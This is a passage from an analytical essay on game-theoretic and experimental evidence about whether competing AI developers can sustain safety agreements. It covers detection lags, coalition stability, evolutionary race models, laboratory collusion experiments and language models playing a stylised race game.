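These figures assume that the end of the race brings no further gain or loss to anyone, and they use the harsher formula, in which a cheat takes the whole market. The exact sizes matter less than how much they depend on detection speed. A group of five can be too large for an agreement to last when detection is slow, but well under the limit when detection is fast.

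New competitors have a similar effect. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that the threat of retaliation deters less when entrants would soon eliminate the joint profit anyway. Two developers who expect a capable rival to enter within months may therefore be unable to keep an agreement that would have lasted without new entrants.

### When the race ends with a prize

If everyone knows which round will be the last, cooperation breaks down. Nobody can punish final-round cheating afterward, so everyone cheats then. Cooperating in the round before can't prevent that, so everyone cheats in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end date avoids this problem, but a large prize for the winner creates another.

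Suppose N equal developers compete for one prize and have no other income. While all hold back, each has a 1/N chance of winning. A developer that cheats wins outright if the race ends before the others notice. If they notice in time, everyone races and each again has a 1/N chance. Cheating can raise a developer's chance of winning but never lower it, even when there are only two developers. An agreement can therefore hold only if racing destroys something that restraint would preserve.

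Safety can play that role. Suppose the prize is worthless after a catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding one is 90% under the agreement but 50% in a race. If e is the chance that the race ends before anyone notices the cheating, keeping the agreement pays when

0.9/N ≥ 0.5 × (e + (1 − e)/N), so N ≤ 1 + 0.8/e.

When e is 10%, nine developers can keep the agreement. At 20%, five can, at 40% only three can, and above 80% not even two can. A decisive prize therefore does not rule out an agreement between two developers, but it makes the number who can keep one depend heavily on how much safer restraint is and how quickly cheating is discovered.

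*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion for two countries. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. Suppose the first to reach AGI gains 100 and the second gains 20, and that accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Accelerating then adds 0.2 × 80, or 16, to its expected gain. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs.

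If that cost is 10 and the countries choose only once, each accelerates whatever it expects the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than mutual restraint would. If the cost is 20, each country prefers caution if it expects the other to be cautious, but still accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate. This is a coordination problem.

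Repetition can rescue restraint even in the first case. In the RAND model, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and the countries collect smaller returns in the meantime. They use a "grim trigger", meaning that both stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Suppose the interim return is 2 each when both are cautious, 1 each when both accelerate, and 3 for a country that accelerates alone. Caution then lasts if

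10 + p/(1 − p) > 16(1 − p) + 2p.

The left side is the safety and better returns in later rounds that a developer gives up if it cheats, and the right side is what it gains before its rival responds. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in a round, the left side is 11 and the right side is 9, so restraint lasts. If the chance is 90%, they are about 10 and 15, and restraint fails. Making the gap between first and second place ten times larger breaks the agreement at a 50% chance per round but not at 10%.

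Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated might accelerate even when these figures favour restraint. Abraham and colleagues also stress that punishment works only if countries can detect each other's cheating.

### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine detection more closely. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

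In the model, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. When each firm sees the other's progress immediately, the outcome depends on the danger of racing, measured as an average hazard rate.

Below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing together outweighs the danger, and no agreement to pace can last if the developers start level. Above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between these limits, pacing and racing are both equilibria. In one example from this range, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races, so slowing alone leaves it slightly worse off.

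In the middle range, a grim trigger can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing. A firm that cheats has no time to build a lead, which removes the temptation behind the price-cutting formula. Pacing also has to start early enough. If safety knowledge is already far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting for it to catch up, so the leader keeps racing.

Developers keep their newest systems private for some time. The model represents this as a fixed lag, L, before a rival can see a new capability. The lag also delays the profits and the danger. A firm that cheats can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts, and keeps that lead afterwards.

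The model's formulas give the longest lag at which pacing can last. Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits at a continuous rate of 100% and lowers its rival's profits at a continuous rate of 90%. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed and that firms discount future profits at 20% a year.

| Hazard rate per year beyond the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
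|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 7% | 3 months |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 23 months |
| 50% or more | Any lag |

The inputs are illustrative, but with them a delay in detection matters most when the danger is moderate. If racing is dangerous enough, a firm paces out of self-interest, even if it cannot watch its rival. Better monitoring does not help if the danger is slight, because both firms would rather race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by placing outside evaluators inside companies to track unreleased systems, and name METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a candidate. But in this version of the model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the delay, so firms that could pace may still fail to coordinate.

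The model has only two firms. With more firms, the agreement would also have to hold despite the member whose progress is hardest to see.

### Stopping for good

The number of firms matters less if stopping is permanent and visible. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh find an upper limit on how far any firm will push the technology. At that limit, each firm can stop knowing that the others will see it and stop too. The reasoning extends to any number of firms, because the last remaining firm also prefers to stop.

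The limit itself can still change as firms join. In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a market while the danger grows with every further step. The limit is 3.5 units of development for two firms, and extending the example to more firms gives 4.3 for five and 4.5 for ten. A firm with no rivals would stop at 1.0, so most of the extra risk-taking comes with the first rival.

This result can fail if a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay. Stopping first may then never be worthwhile, and it becomes an equilibrium for firms to race until disaster. In an example with constant danger, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time.

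Doubt about a rival's willingness to stop is more damaging. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, both firms race forever in every equilibrium if each thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is below about 9%. This threshold is low because the danger is high. The paper gives no threshold for more than two firms, but doubts would probably compound with each added rival, as they do when several developers must all keep a promise.

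Faster news can also undermine an agreement to stop when trust is low. If each firm puts the chance at about 8%, reducing the average delay from three units to one means that stopping together is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when the average delay is below about 0.6 units.

### Who joins an agreement

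In the models so far, every developer is part of the agreement. A developer may instead stay out and benefit from the restraint of those that join.

Suppose a developer loses 10 by holding back, but makes the world safer by an amount worth 3 to every developer, including itself. If k developers agree to hold back, each of them receives 3k − 10 and each developer outside the agreement receives 3k. With three members, each would get −1, so they would not hold back. With four, each gets 2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop holding back and the one that left would get 0 instead of 2, so it stays.

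Each member of a group of five would receive 5 but could leave and receive 12, because the other four would still hold back. For the same reason, nobody wants to join a group of four. Four is therefore the only stable size at which anyone holds back. It is the smallest whole number above 10/3 and does not depend on the number of developers in the field.

D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) introduced this test of stability in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership*, a study of cartels with outside competitors. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. An agreement among four developers meets both conditions whether they are the whole industry or a tenth of a field of forty.

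In the larger field of forty developers, each would get a payoff of 110 if all held back. If only four did, each of those four would get 2 and each outsider would get 12. The developers could make an agreement that takes effect only if all forty sign. But a developer that refused would have little reason to believe the others' threat to give up, because the other 39 could still get 107 each by holding back without it.

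Barrett (1994) applied the same stability tests to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. He found that a treaty can attract many countries when cooperation adds little, but only a few when it would add a lot. In the example, if one developer's restraint were worth 0.3 to each developer instead of 3, a stable group in a field of forty would have 34 members, but each would gain only 0.2. Even universal restraint would give each developer 2.

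The example favors small coalitions in one respect, because it assumes that each member's cost is the same however many outsiders there are and that outsiders gain none of the business members lose. If customers moved to the outsiders, holding back would cost members more and staying out would be more profitable. A small coalition also leaves most of the danger in place when outsiders have similar systems. Similarly, one lab's restraint achieves far less than a common rule in Gan's model.

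In *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many* (1973), the economist Reinhard Selten showed how sharply participation in a cartel can fall as the number of firms grows. In his model, firms decide whether to join cartel talks, those that join can agree to binding limits on output, and then every firm chooses how much to produce. If all the firms join, they split the monopoly profit, say 100, equally. If one stays out while the rest restrict their output, it earns 25. With four firms, each member's share is also 25, so no firm gains by staying out. With six, the share is only about 17, so a firm earns more by staying out while the others restrict their output.

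The exact numbers depend on Selten's assumptions of linear demand and equal costs, so it does not follow that five AI developers would be too many. But in his model, agreements fail in larger groups because some firms stay out, even though those that sign cannot cheat. Better monitoring would not solve that problem, whereas a law that bound every developer would remove the option of staying out.

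## Evolutionary models of small and large fields

Unlike the models above, evolutionary models don't assume that developers work out in advance what each choice will bring them. Each developer follows a policy, restrained or unrestrained, and successful policies spread because other developers copy them or because new companies that follow them replace failed ones. These models also include luck, which the market-share formula for Alder leaves out and which matters more in a small field than in a large one.

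### Chance and selection

The standard model is the Moran process, which Jamieson-Lane and Hauert (2013) describe in *Fixation probabilities on superstars, revisited and revised*. A population of fixed size N contains two types. At each step, one member, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, produces a copy of itself, and the copy replaces a member chosen at random. This continues until only one type is left.

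For AI, N is the number of developers, and a copy is an existing developer that adopts another's policy or a new company that follows it. If restrained developers have a relative fitness r of 0.9, each passes on its policy nine times for every ten times an unrestrained developer does.

Whatever the current mix, the next change is r times as likely to add a restrained developer as to remove one. Let ρ be the probability that a single restrained developer's policy takes over the whole field. A second restrained developer then adds ρ/r to the probability of takeover, a third adds ρ/r², and so on until all N are restrained and the probability is 1. So

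ρ × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1, which gives ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

With three developers, the sum in brackets is 1 + 1.11 + 1.23, or about 3.35, so ρ is 0.30. If restraint were no disadvantage, each developer's policy would take over with probability 1/N.

| Developers | One restrained developer takes over, if restraint costs nothing | One restrained developer takes over, if r = 0.9 | One unrestrained developer takes over a restrained field | Share of time the field is restrained |
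|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 37% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 15% | 28% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.06% | 10% | 0.6% |

With three developers, the disadvantage lowers the chance of takeover by only a tenth, too small a difference to detect by watching one industry. With fifty, it makes takeover about 35 times less likely.

A single developer is less likely to convert 49 others than to convert two, so the last column gives a fairer comparison. It assumes that developers very occasionally change policy on their own, equally often in each direction. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) compares the two takeover probabilities to find which state lasts longer. The ratio of these probabilities here is r^(N−1), so restraint prevails almost half the time among three developers and almost never among fifty.

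Under a rule given by Traulsen and Hauert, chance dominates if the number of developers times the strength of selection is far below 1, and selection dominates if it is far above 1. With a 10% disadvantage, the product is 0.3 for three developers, 1 for ten and 5 for fifty. The dividing line is therefore around ten developers, but it would be around a hundred if restraint reduced a developer's fitness by only 1%. If restraint halved fitness, selection would have a clear effect even among three developers, where restraint's chance of taking over would fall to 14%, from 33% with no disadvantage.

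Chance can also spread a reckless policy through a small field when that policy has no advantage, and this can happen quickly. If two of four developers are restrained and restraint carries no disadvantage, all four will follow the same policy after about nine steps on average. With 25 restrained developers out of 50, it takes about 1,700 steps.

The pattern of copying can matter as much as the number of developers. Jamieson-Lane and Hauert describe a chain in which each member can pass its type only to the next. Nothing can replace the first member, so its type always prevails, whatever its fitness. A field of fifty developers that followed one leader in this way would be as restrained as the leader. The result changes if the leader also copies its followers. In a large star-shaped network, where every member exchanges policies with a central one, a type with a fitness of 0.9 fares roughly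 as if its fitness were 0.81, so selection against restraint is stronger than in a field without a centre.

### Getting ahead by harming a rival

The table above holds r at 0.9 for any number of developers. But r depends on how a developer does relative to its rivals, and in a small field a developer can improve its relative position by making its rivals worse off.

*Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the concept of evolutionary stability to small populations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a rare alternative cannot spread. In a small population, an individual can gain a relative advantage by lowering the others' average success, even if it also harms itself, whereas in a huge population it barely affects that average. Biologists call this behavior spite, which *An evolutionarily stable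 strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* (1979) defines as harming oneself in order to harm another more.

Without an agreement, the two firms that could jointly earn 36 each earn 16, and neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If one raises its output by a quarter, the price falls, and it earns 15 while its rival earns 12. A firm interested only in its own profit would not do this, but the higher output spreads if investors back whichever firm is ahead or managers copy that firm.

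Suppose there are twenty firms, and an aggressive move lowers the aggressor's payoff by 1 and a single rival's by 4. The average rival loses 4/19, or about 0.2, so the aggressor falls behind the average rival. With these numbers, harming one rival improves a firm's relative standing only if there are fewer than five firms.

Harm that falls on all rivals at once does not fade in this way. The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that identical firms that copy the most profitable one, and occasionally experiment, end up producing so much that the price falls to the cost of making the last unit, whether there are two firms or twenty. Copying changes behaviour most when there are few firms, because in the example, two firms pursuing only their own profit would produce 67% of that output, while twenty would produce 95%.

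A pause has the opposite effect to spite, because it helps rivals while setting back the developer that pauses. Suppose a pause lowers a developer's fitness by 10% and its rivals share what it loses. With two developers, the other one gains all of it, and r falls to 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. With twenty, each rival gains so little that r stays close to 0.9. Even in a field of two, the rival's gain reduces a restrained developer's chance of takeover only from 47% to 45%, so luck still matters far more.

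A developer may also be measured against fewer rivals than actually exist. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) argue in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* that the standard equation for evolution in large populations rules out spite. They propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes instead of the state of the whole population. By the same logic, a company in a field of fifty could face the same temptations as a duopolist if its investors compared it with only one other company.

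### Safe and unsafe teams in a race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies evolutionary game theory directly to AI. Teams must complete a number of development steps, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe teams pay for precautions and work at speed 1. Unsafe teams skip them and work at a higher speed s, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything they have gained. A third type starts out safe and becomes unsafe if it sees a rival acting unsafely. Teams tend to copy others that earn more.

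When the prize is close and large, it outweighs every other cost and benefit. Take the prize divided by the time a safe team needs as the unit. Two safe teams each earn 1/2. Two unsafe teams share the prize too, but they finish s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1 − p)s/2. The teams are collectively better off being safe if

1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, so p > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe team that meets a safe one always finishes first and earns (1 − p)s, while the safe team earns nothing. If a team is equally likely to meet either type, safety pays better only if

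1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), so p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. If the disaster risk is between them, safety is better for the teams as a group, but copying leads them away from it. An earlier version of the work, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), shows how sharply behavior can change. The simulated population is unsafe 81% of the time at a disaster risk of 0.75, but almost never at 0.9.

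The supporting information for *To regulate or not* extends the race to N teams. A safe team now earns its share of the prize only if every other team is safe too, while a single unsafe team can win everything. The upper threshold becomes

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

| Teams in the race | Safety is collectively better above | Copying favours safety above |
|---|---|---|
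| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

Most of the change comes with the first few extra teams. Beyond five, there is little room left for the upper threshold to rise.

These figures depend on severe assumptions. If an unsafe winner suffers a disaster, the safe team it beat still gets nothing. If the safe team could instead finish and collect the prize, the same calculation for two teams would give an upper threshold of 0.54 instead of 0.78. "Collectively better" covers only the teams' own earnings. Han and colleagues find that the thresholds do not move if a disaster also hurts the other teams in the race, but they do not count harm to the public. Counting it would make safety worthwhile at a lower risk than 0.33.

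If the prize is far away, income along the way matters more than winning, and safe teams do better. Over some range of risks, copying still leads to a worse result, but in this case because teams become more cautious than is best for them. Adding teams widens that range as well.

### Developers of unequal influence

In the race model, every team is equally likely to meet and copy every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the teams on networks, where they race against and copy only their neighbours. Giving each team four neighbours on a grid hardly changes the results. But on networks where a few hubs have many links and most teams have few, safe conduct survives at much lower levels of disaster risk when the prize is close. Copying still leads to unsafe conduct in some of the range where it did before.

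Well-connected teams tend to be safer in these short races. Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some teams permanently safe, starting with the best connected. Unsafe conduct fell sharply as the hubs were made safe, and adding less connected teams afterwards had little further effect. When the prize was far away, making only the team at the largest hub permanently safe, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the risk was low and the teams would have earned more by being less careful.

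The model does not establish that a field dominated by a few large developers is safer. A hub in the model takes part in more races than other teams and adds up its winnings from all of them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's winnings by its number of links, the safety benefit of hubs largely disappeared. The benefit therefore depends on hubs earning more in total and so being copied more, not just on their having many links. The simulated networks also had at least 100 teams, so a hub had many followers to influence. Alder's largest rival has three competitors, none of which is obviously inclined to follow it.

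### Planning instead of copying

Evolutionary game theory does not fit frontier AI developers well. Traulsen and Hauert describe it as dealing with populations "instead of two (or few) players", and they describe the players as imitating success without analysing the situation. Frontier developers are few, they employ people to anticipate what rivals will do, and they can negotiate.

Han and colleagues' race model can be used to measure how much this matters. In it, N teams compete in each race, drawn from a population of 100 teams that learn from each other. A safe policy can spread because safe teams do well in races where everyone is safe, and teams in other races copy them. If the N teams are the whole field, there are no other races to learn from. An unsafe team then does better than a safe one unless there is a disaster, in which case it does no worse. As long as only the prize matters,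 copying doesn't favour safety at any risk of disaster below 100%. Schaffer's theory addresses this small-field problem, in which doing better than rivals is not the same as doing well.

Teams that calculate their own earnings would behave differently. If all the others are safe, a team earns 1/N by being safe and (1 − p)s by being the only unsafe one, so it stays safe if p is above 1 − 1/(Ns). A binding agreement to be safe would work at lower values of p, because every team gains from one whenever p exceeds 1 − 1/s.

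| Teams in the race | Lowest risk at which a binding agreement benefits all | Lowest risk at which a team stays safe if it expects the others to | Lowest risk at which copying favours safety, if the teams are part of a large field | The same, if the teams are the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 | None |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.94 | None |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 | None |

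For two developers, the choice of model affects the outcome more than the number of teams does in any column. At a disaster risk of 0.7, two developers that calculate and trust each other would both be safe, while two that copy whoever is ahead would both end up unsafe. Calculating without trust does not help, because a team that expects even one unsafe rival has no chance of winning if it stays safe. Experiments, some using versions of this game, can test which model better describes how people behave.

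The Moran probabilities are also limited when the field is small, because a 30% chance of takeover describes how often takeover would happen across many separate three-developer industries, and there is only one AI industry. Its course could depend on a single board's decision or a single law, neither of which the model includes. Selection better describes the hundreds of companies that build products on other developers' models, because none of them can control the whole field and copying a successful competitor is often easier than working out the best policy.

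## Laboratory experiments with groups of different sizes

The models above rest on different assumptions about how people behave when they lose something by holding back and their rivals may not do the same. Economists can put people in that position in a laboratory, pay them according to their results, and change only the number of players. Most of these experiments concern prices or output, not safety, but participants face a similar temptation to profit from others' restraint.

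### Sellers who cannot talk

*Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) studied markets with two, three, four and five sellers who could not communicate. Each seller chose how much to produce in each round. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. The sellers' combined profit would be highest at a total output of 49.5 units. If each seller maximised its own profit given what the others produced, total output would be 66 units with two sellers, about 79 with four and 82.5 with five.

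Pairs held back somewhat and produced less than 66. Markets with four or more sellers produced about as much as self-interested sellers would, or more. The models of copying predict output above that level, but it is hard to explain if players calculate their own best choice.

Later experiments mostly support this result. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Roux and Thöni replicated it in 2015, and a 2018 meta-analysis by Horstmann and colleagues found more unspoken collusion with two firms than with three or four. Waichman and colleagues also found more collusion among two sellers than among three, but the difference was not statistically significant when the players were managers.

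Competition on price is harsher. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) recruited 168 students for markets with two, four, six or eight sellers, with six markets of each size. Each market had 300 simulated customers, who would each pay up to 100 for one unit and all bought from the cheapest seller. Production cost nothing. Each group of students stayed together for 29 rounds without communicating, then for 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices.

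| Sellers | Average selling price without talk | Average selling price with talk | Share of rounds with talk at a price of 99 or 100 | Chance of returning to 99 or 100 in the round after a lower price, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 75% | 19% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 77% | 12% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 53% | 13% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 36% | 5% |

Without communication, only pairs kept prices well above cost. Some sellers in the larger markets kept asking for high prices as a signal to the others, so the average asking price was 18 in markets of four and 29 in markets of eight. The selling price still fell, because one seller with a low price was enough to take every customer. A larger group can therefore fail to sustain cooperation even if its typical member is no less cooperative than in a smaller group.

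### What conversation adds

Talk raised the price in all 24 of these markets. It added about 43 points for two sellers, 75 for four, 63 for six and 54 for eight. Pairs gained less because they already did fairly well without talking. The peak at four is uncertain because the difference between the gains for four and two sellers was only marginally significant (p = 0.055), and the gains for six and eight did not differ significantly from the gain for four.

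When groups could talk, average prices still fell as markets grew, but results varied widely. Some groups of six kept prices close to 100, while prices in others collapsed. Larger groups also had more trouble recovering. Once the price had dropped below 99, a pair had a 19% chance of restoring it in the next round and a group of eight had a 5% chance, even though members of both could discuss what had gone wrong.

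The critical discount factor predicts these results poorly. After round 20 of each phase, the chance of another round was 5/6. With that as the discount factor, the price-cutting formula allows an agreement among up to six sellers, whether or not they can talk. But four sellers who could not talk sold at a price of 6, while eight who could talk averaged 55. The formula only covers whether keeping an agreement would be profitable. Sellers also have to settle on an agreement and believe that the others will keep it.

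Groups that had talked kept charging higher prices after they could no longer communicate. Fonseca and Normann let six other groups of four exchange messages in the first phase but not in the second. Their average price in the second phase was 67, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. Practice alone does not explain this, because groups that played both phases in silence never averaged more than 6.

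The kind of communication matters too. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) describes experiments by Harrington and colleagues, mainly with two or three sellers. Open conversation led to prices near the monopoly level throughout. Non-binding price announcements had only a moderate effect, and only with two sellers. AI developers' public statements about safety may be more like such announcements than like a negotiation.

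Fonseca and colleagues also ran an experiment with 180 participants, using the same demand and cost as Huck and colleagues. Groups of two, four or six chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs again held back most easily when participants couldn't talk, but when they could, the number of sellers had no significant effect on the outcome. There were only six to nine markets of each kind, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

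A likely reason for the difference from the price experiment is that sellers gain less from cheating when they choose quantities, as in the models of agreements. With six sellers in the quantity market, the most profitable way to cheat roughly doubles a seller's profit for the round. In the price market, undercutting an agreed price of 100 by one point multiplies the seller's profit by about six.

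A 2010 meta-study of dilemma games by Balliet, which Fonseca and colleagues cite, found that communication helped larger groups more. Balliet conceded that the data included too few large groups for a thorough test.

These markets can isolate the effect of group size better than records of real industries can, because the experimenter sets the number of sellers and decides who may talk. The specific numbers are much less transferable. Students in the price experiment earned an average of £13.71, and nobody's job or company was at stake. All the sellers had identical costs, saw every price after each round and never faced a newcomer. Real developers lack these advantages, but they can negotiate for months, hire monitors and sign contracts. The results therefore do not establish that four AI developers are too many, or that eight could agree if they talked. They better support the conclusion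 that the number of participants matters most when they cannot talk to each other.

### Contributing to a shared fund

Economists also study cooperation with public-goods games. Each player receives tokens and decides how many to put into a shared fund. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it. In the fund, it pays m, the individual return to contributing, to every member of the group, including the contributor. When m is below 1, a player earns more by keeping every token, but when m times the number of players is above 1, the group earns most if everyone contributes everything.

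In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988), Mark Isaac and James Walker compared groups of four and ten at individual returns of 0.3 and 0.75. At 0.75, the larger groups contributed about as much as the smaller ones, and at 0.3 they contributed more. The individual return affected contributions more than group size did. In 1994, Isaac, Walker and Arlington Williams extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. At a return of 0.3, these groups contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of four and ten did. Some participants played for extra course credit instead of cash.

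This design separates the effect of group size from the effect of each person's return on a contribution, which often change together. If a token contributed to a shared fund is worth 3 in total, each person receives 0.75 in a group of four but only 0.3 in a group of ten. Contributions then fall as the group grows, but the lower individual return can explain the fall even if size itself has no effect. If the return instead stays at 0.3 while the group grows from four to ten, a contributed token's total value rises from 1.2 to 3, while its owner still gains only 0.7 by keeping it.

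Models of AI races differ in the same way. In the coalition example, a developer that held back lost 10 and made the world safer by an amount worth 3 to each developer, so its individual return was 0.3 regardless of the number of developers. In Gan's main version, each of N labs creates one Nth of the danger, so a lab gains less safety from its own caution as the number of labs grows. The public-goods experiments suggest that people would become less cautious as labs were added in Gan's version, but not necessarily in the coalition example.

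However, a player who keeps a token in a public-goods game takes nothing from those who contribute, whereas a developer that pauses may lose customers to one that does not, as a seller in the price market loses them to a lower-priced rival. Public-goods games are therefore a better guide to how people treat a shared benefit such as safety than to how they respond when restraint strengthens a rival.

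### People in a two-player AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a race based on the model by Han and colleagues. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 points if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6.

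The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. These rules give the following expected earnings for a race of average length.

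| Maximum risk | Each player if both are always safe | Each player if both are always unsafe | Always-unsafe player against an always-safe one | Observed share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do far better if both are always safe, but each still has an incentive to cheat a little. Even at the highest risk level, a player who is unsafe just once in a nine-round race against an always-safe rival wins the whole prize with at most a 10% chance of a setback, and so expects about 99 points instead of 59.

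Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. They then added the 10% level, where unsafe choices were about 8 percentage points more common. That comparison is weaker evidence because the players may have differed in other ways. For example, 69% of those at the 10% level were South African, compared with 23% at 60%. The difference in unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in an analysis of later rounds that controlled for nationality, age and other characteristics.

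People were also much less sensitive to risk than an evolutionary model with strong selection predicts. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) give the model's predictions as 99%, 98% and 2% unsafe play at the three risk levels. To fit the actual choices, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume very weak selection and frequent random changes of strategy.

Their better-known findings come from an exploratory analysis of patterns they looked for after seeing the main result. The rival's last move had the clearest influence on a player's choice. Among players who had just chosen the safe option, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen the unsafe one. In the type of analysis registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout, the odds ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical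 significance.

The evidence that players took more risks when they were behind is weaker. If both players had made safe choices in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). It also did not hold in every situation. In a simpler analysis that did not separate cases by the players' previous moves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafely, perhaps because unsafe moves had put them ahead.

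Every race had two players, so the experiment does not measure the effect of having more players. But if people respond to a single unsafe rival, more rivals would give them more occasions to do so. For example, if each rival independently had a 20% chance of acting unsafely in a given round, a player would see at least one unsafe move in 20% of rounds with one rival and 59% with four. It is unknown whether one unsafe rival among four would provoke the same response as a lone unsafe rival.

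A setback in this race also harmed only the reckless winner, who lost their earnings. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous system would have to consider harm to others, legal liability and its reputation, which an experiment with a £2 prize cannot reproduce.

### Language models as racers

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same race in groups of up to five. In two-player races, the average share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 56% for people.

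Only two small OpenAI models played in larger groups. All the players in a race were copies of the same model, and there were ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

| Model | Unsafe choices with 3 players | With 4 players | With 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play increased from three players to four, then fell with more players, so these races show no steady effect of group size. They also have no matched two-player version. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 54% of the time in pairs and 84% in groups of three, but those races differed in other ways too, so the increase can't be attributed to the third player.

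The payoffs changed with the number of players as well. Each round offered a fixed benefit of 4 points to divide among all players, and each safe player gave up 1 point. When everyone was safe, each player earned 1 point a round in a pair, nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 points in a group of five. As in the public-goods games, this makes an effect of group size hard to interpret.

Another difficulty is that a model can produce a plausible series of moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The larger races used other models, which may have followed the game better or worse.

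The wording of the prompt affected the models much more than group size did. Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, while the largest difference between group sizes was 11 points. Human players' willingness to gamble, measured before the race, had almost no relation to their choices. The model races are therefore weak evidence about companies run by people. They are more relevant to companies that let AI agents make competitive decisions, where the choice of model and its instructions could matter more than the number of competitors.

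## The record of cartels and supplier agreements

Companies in a cartel agree to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They risk far more by trusting each other than the students in the price experiments, who could lose only a few pounds, and some have kept their agreements for decades. Cartels range in size from two vitamin producers to hundreds of brewers, so their records provide another test of whether small groups are better at keeping agreements.

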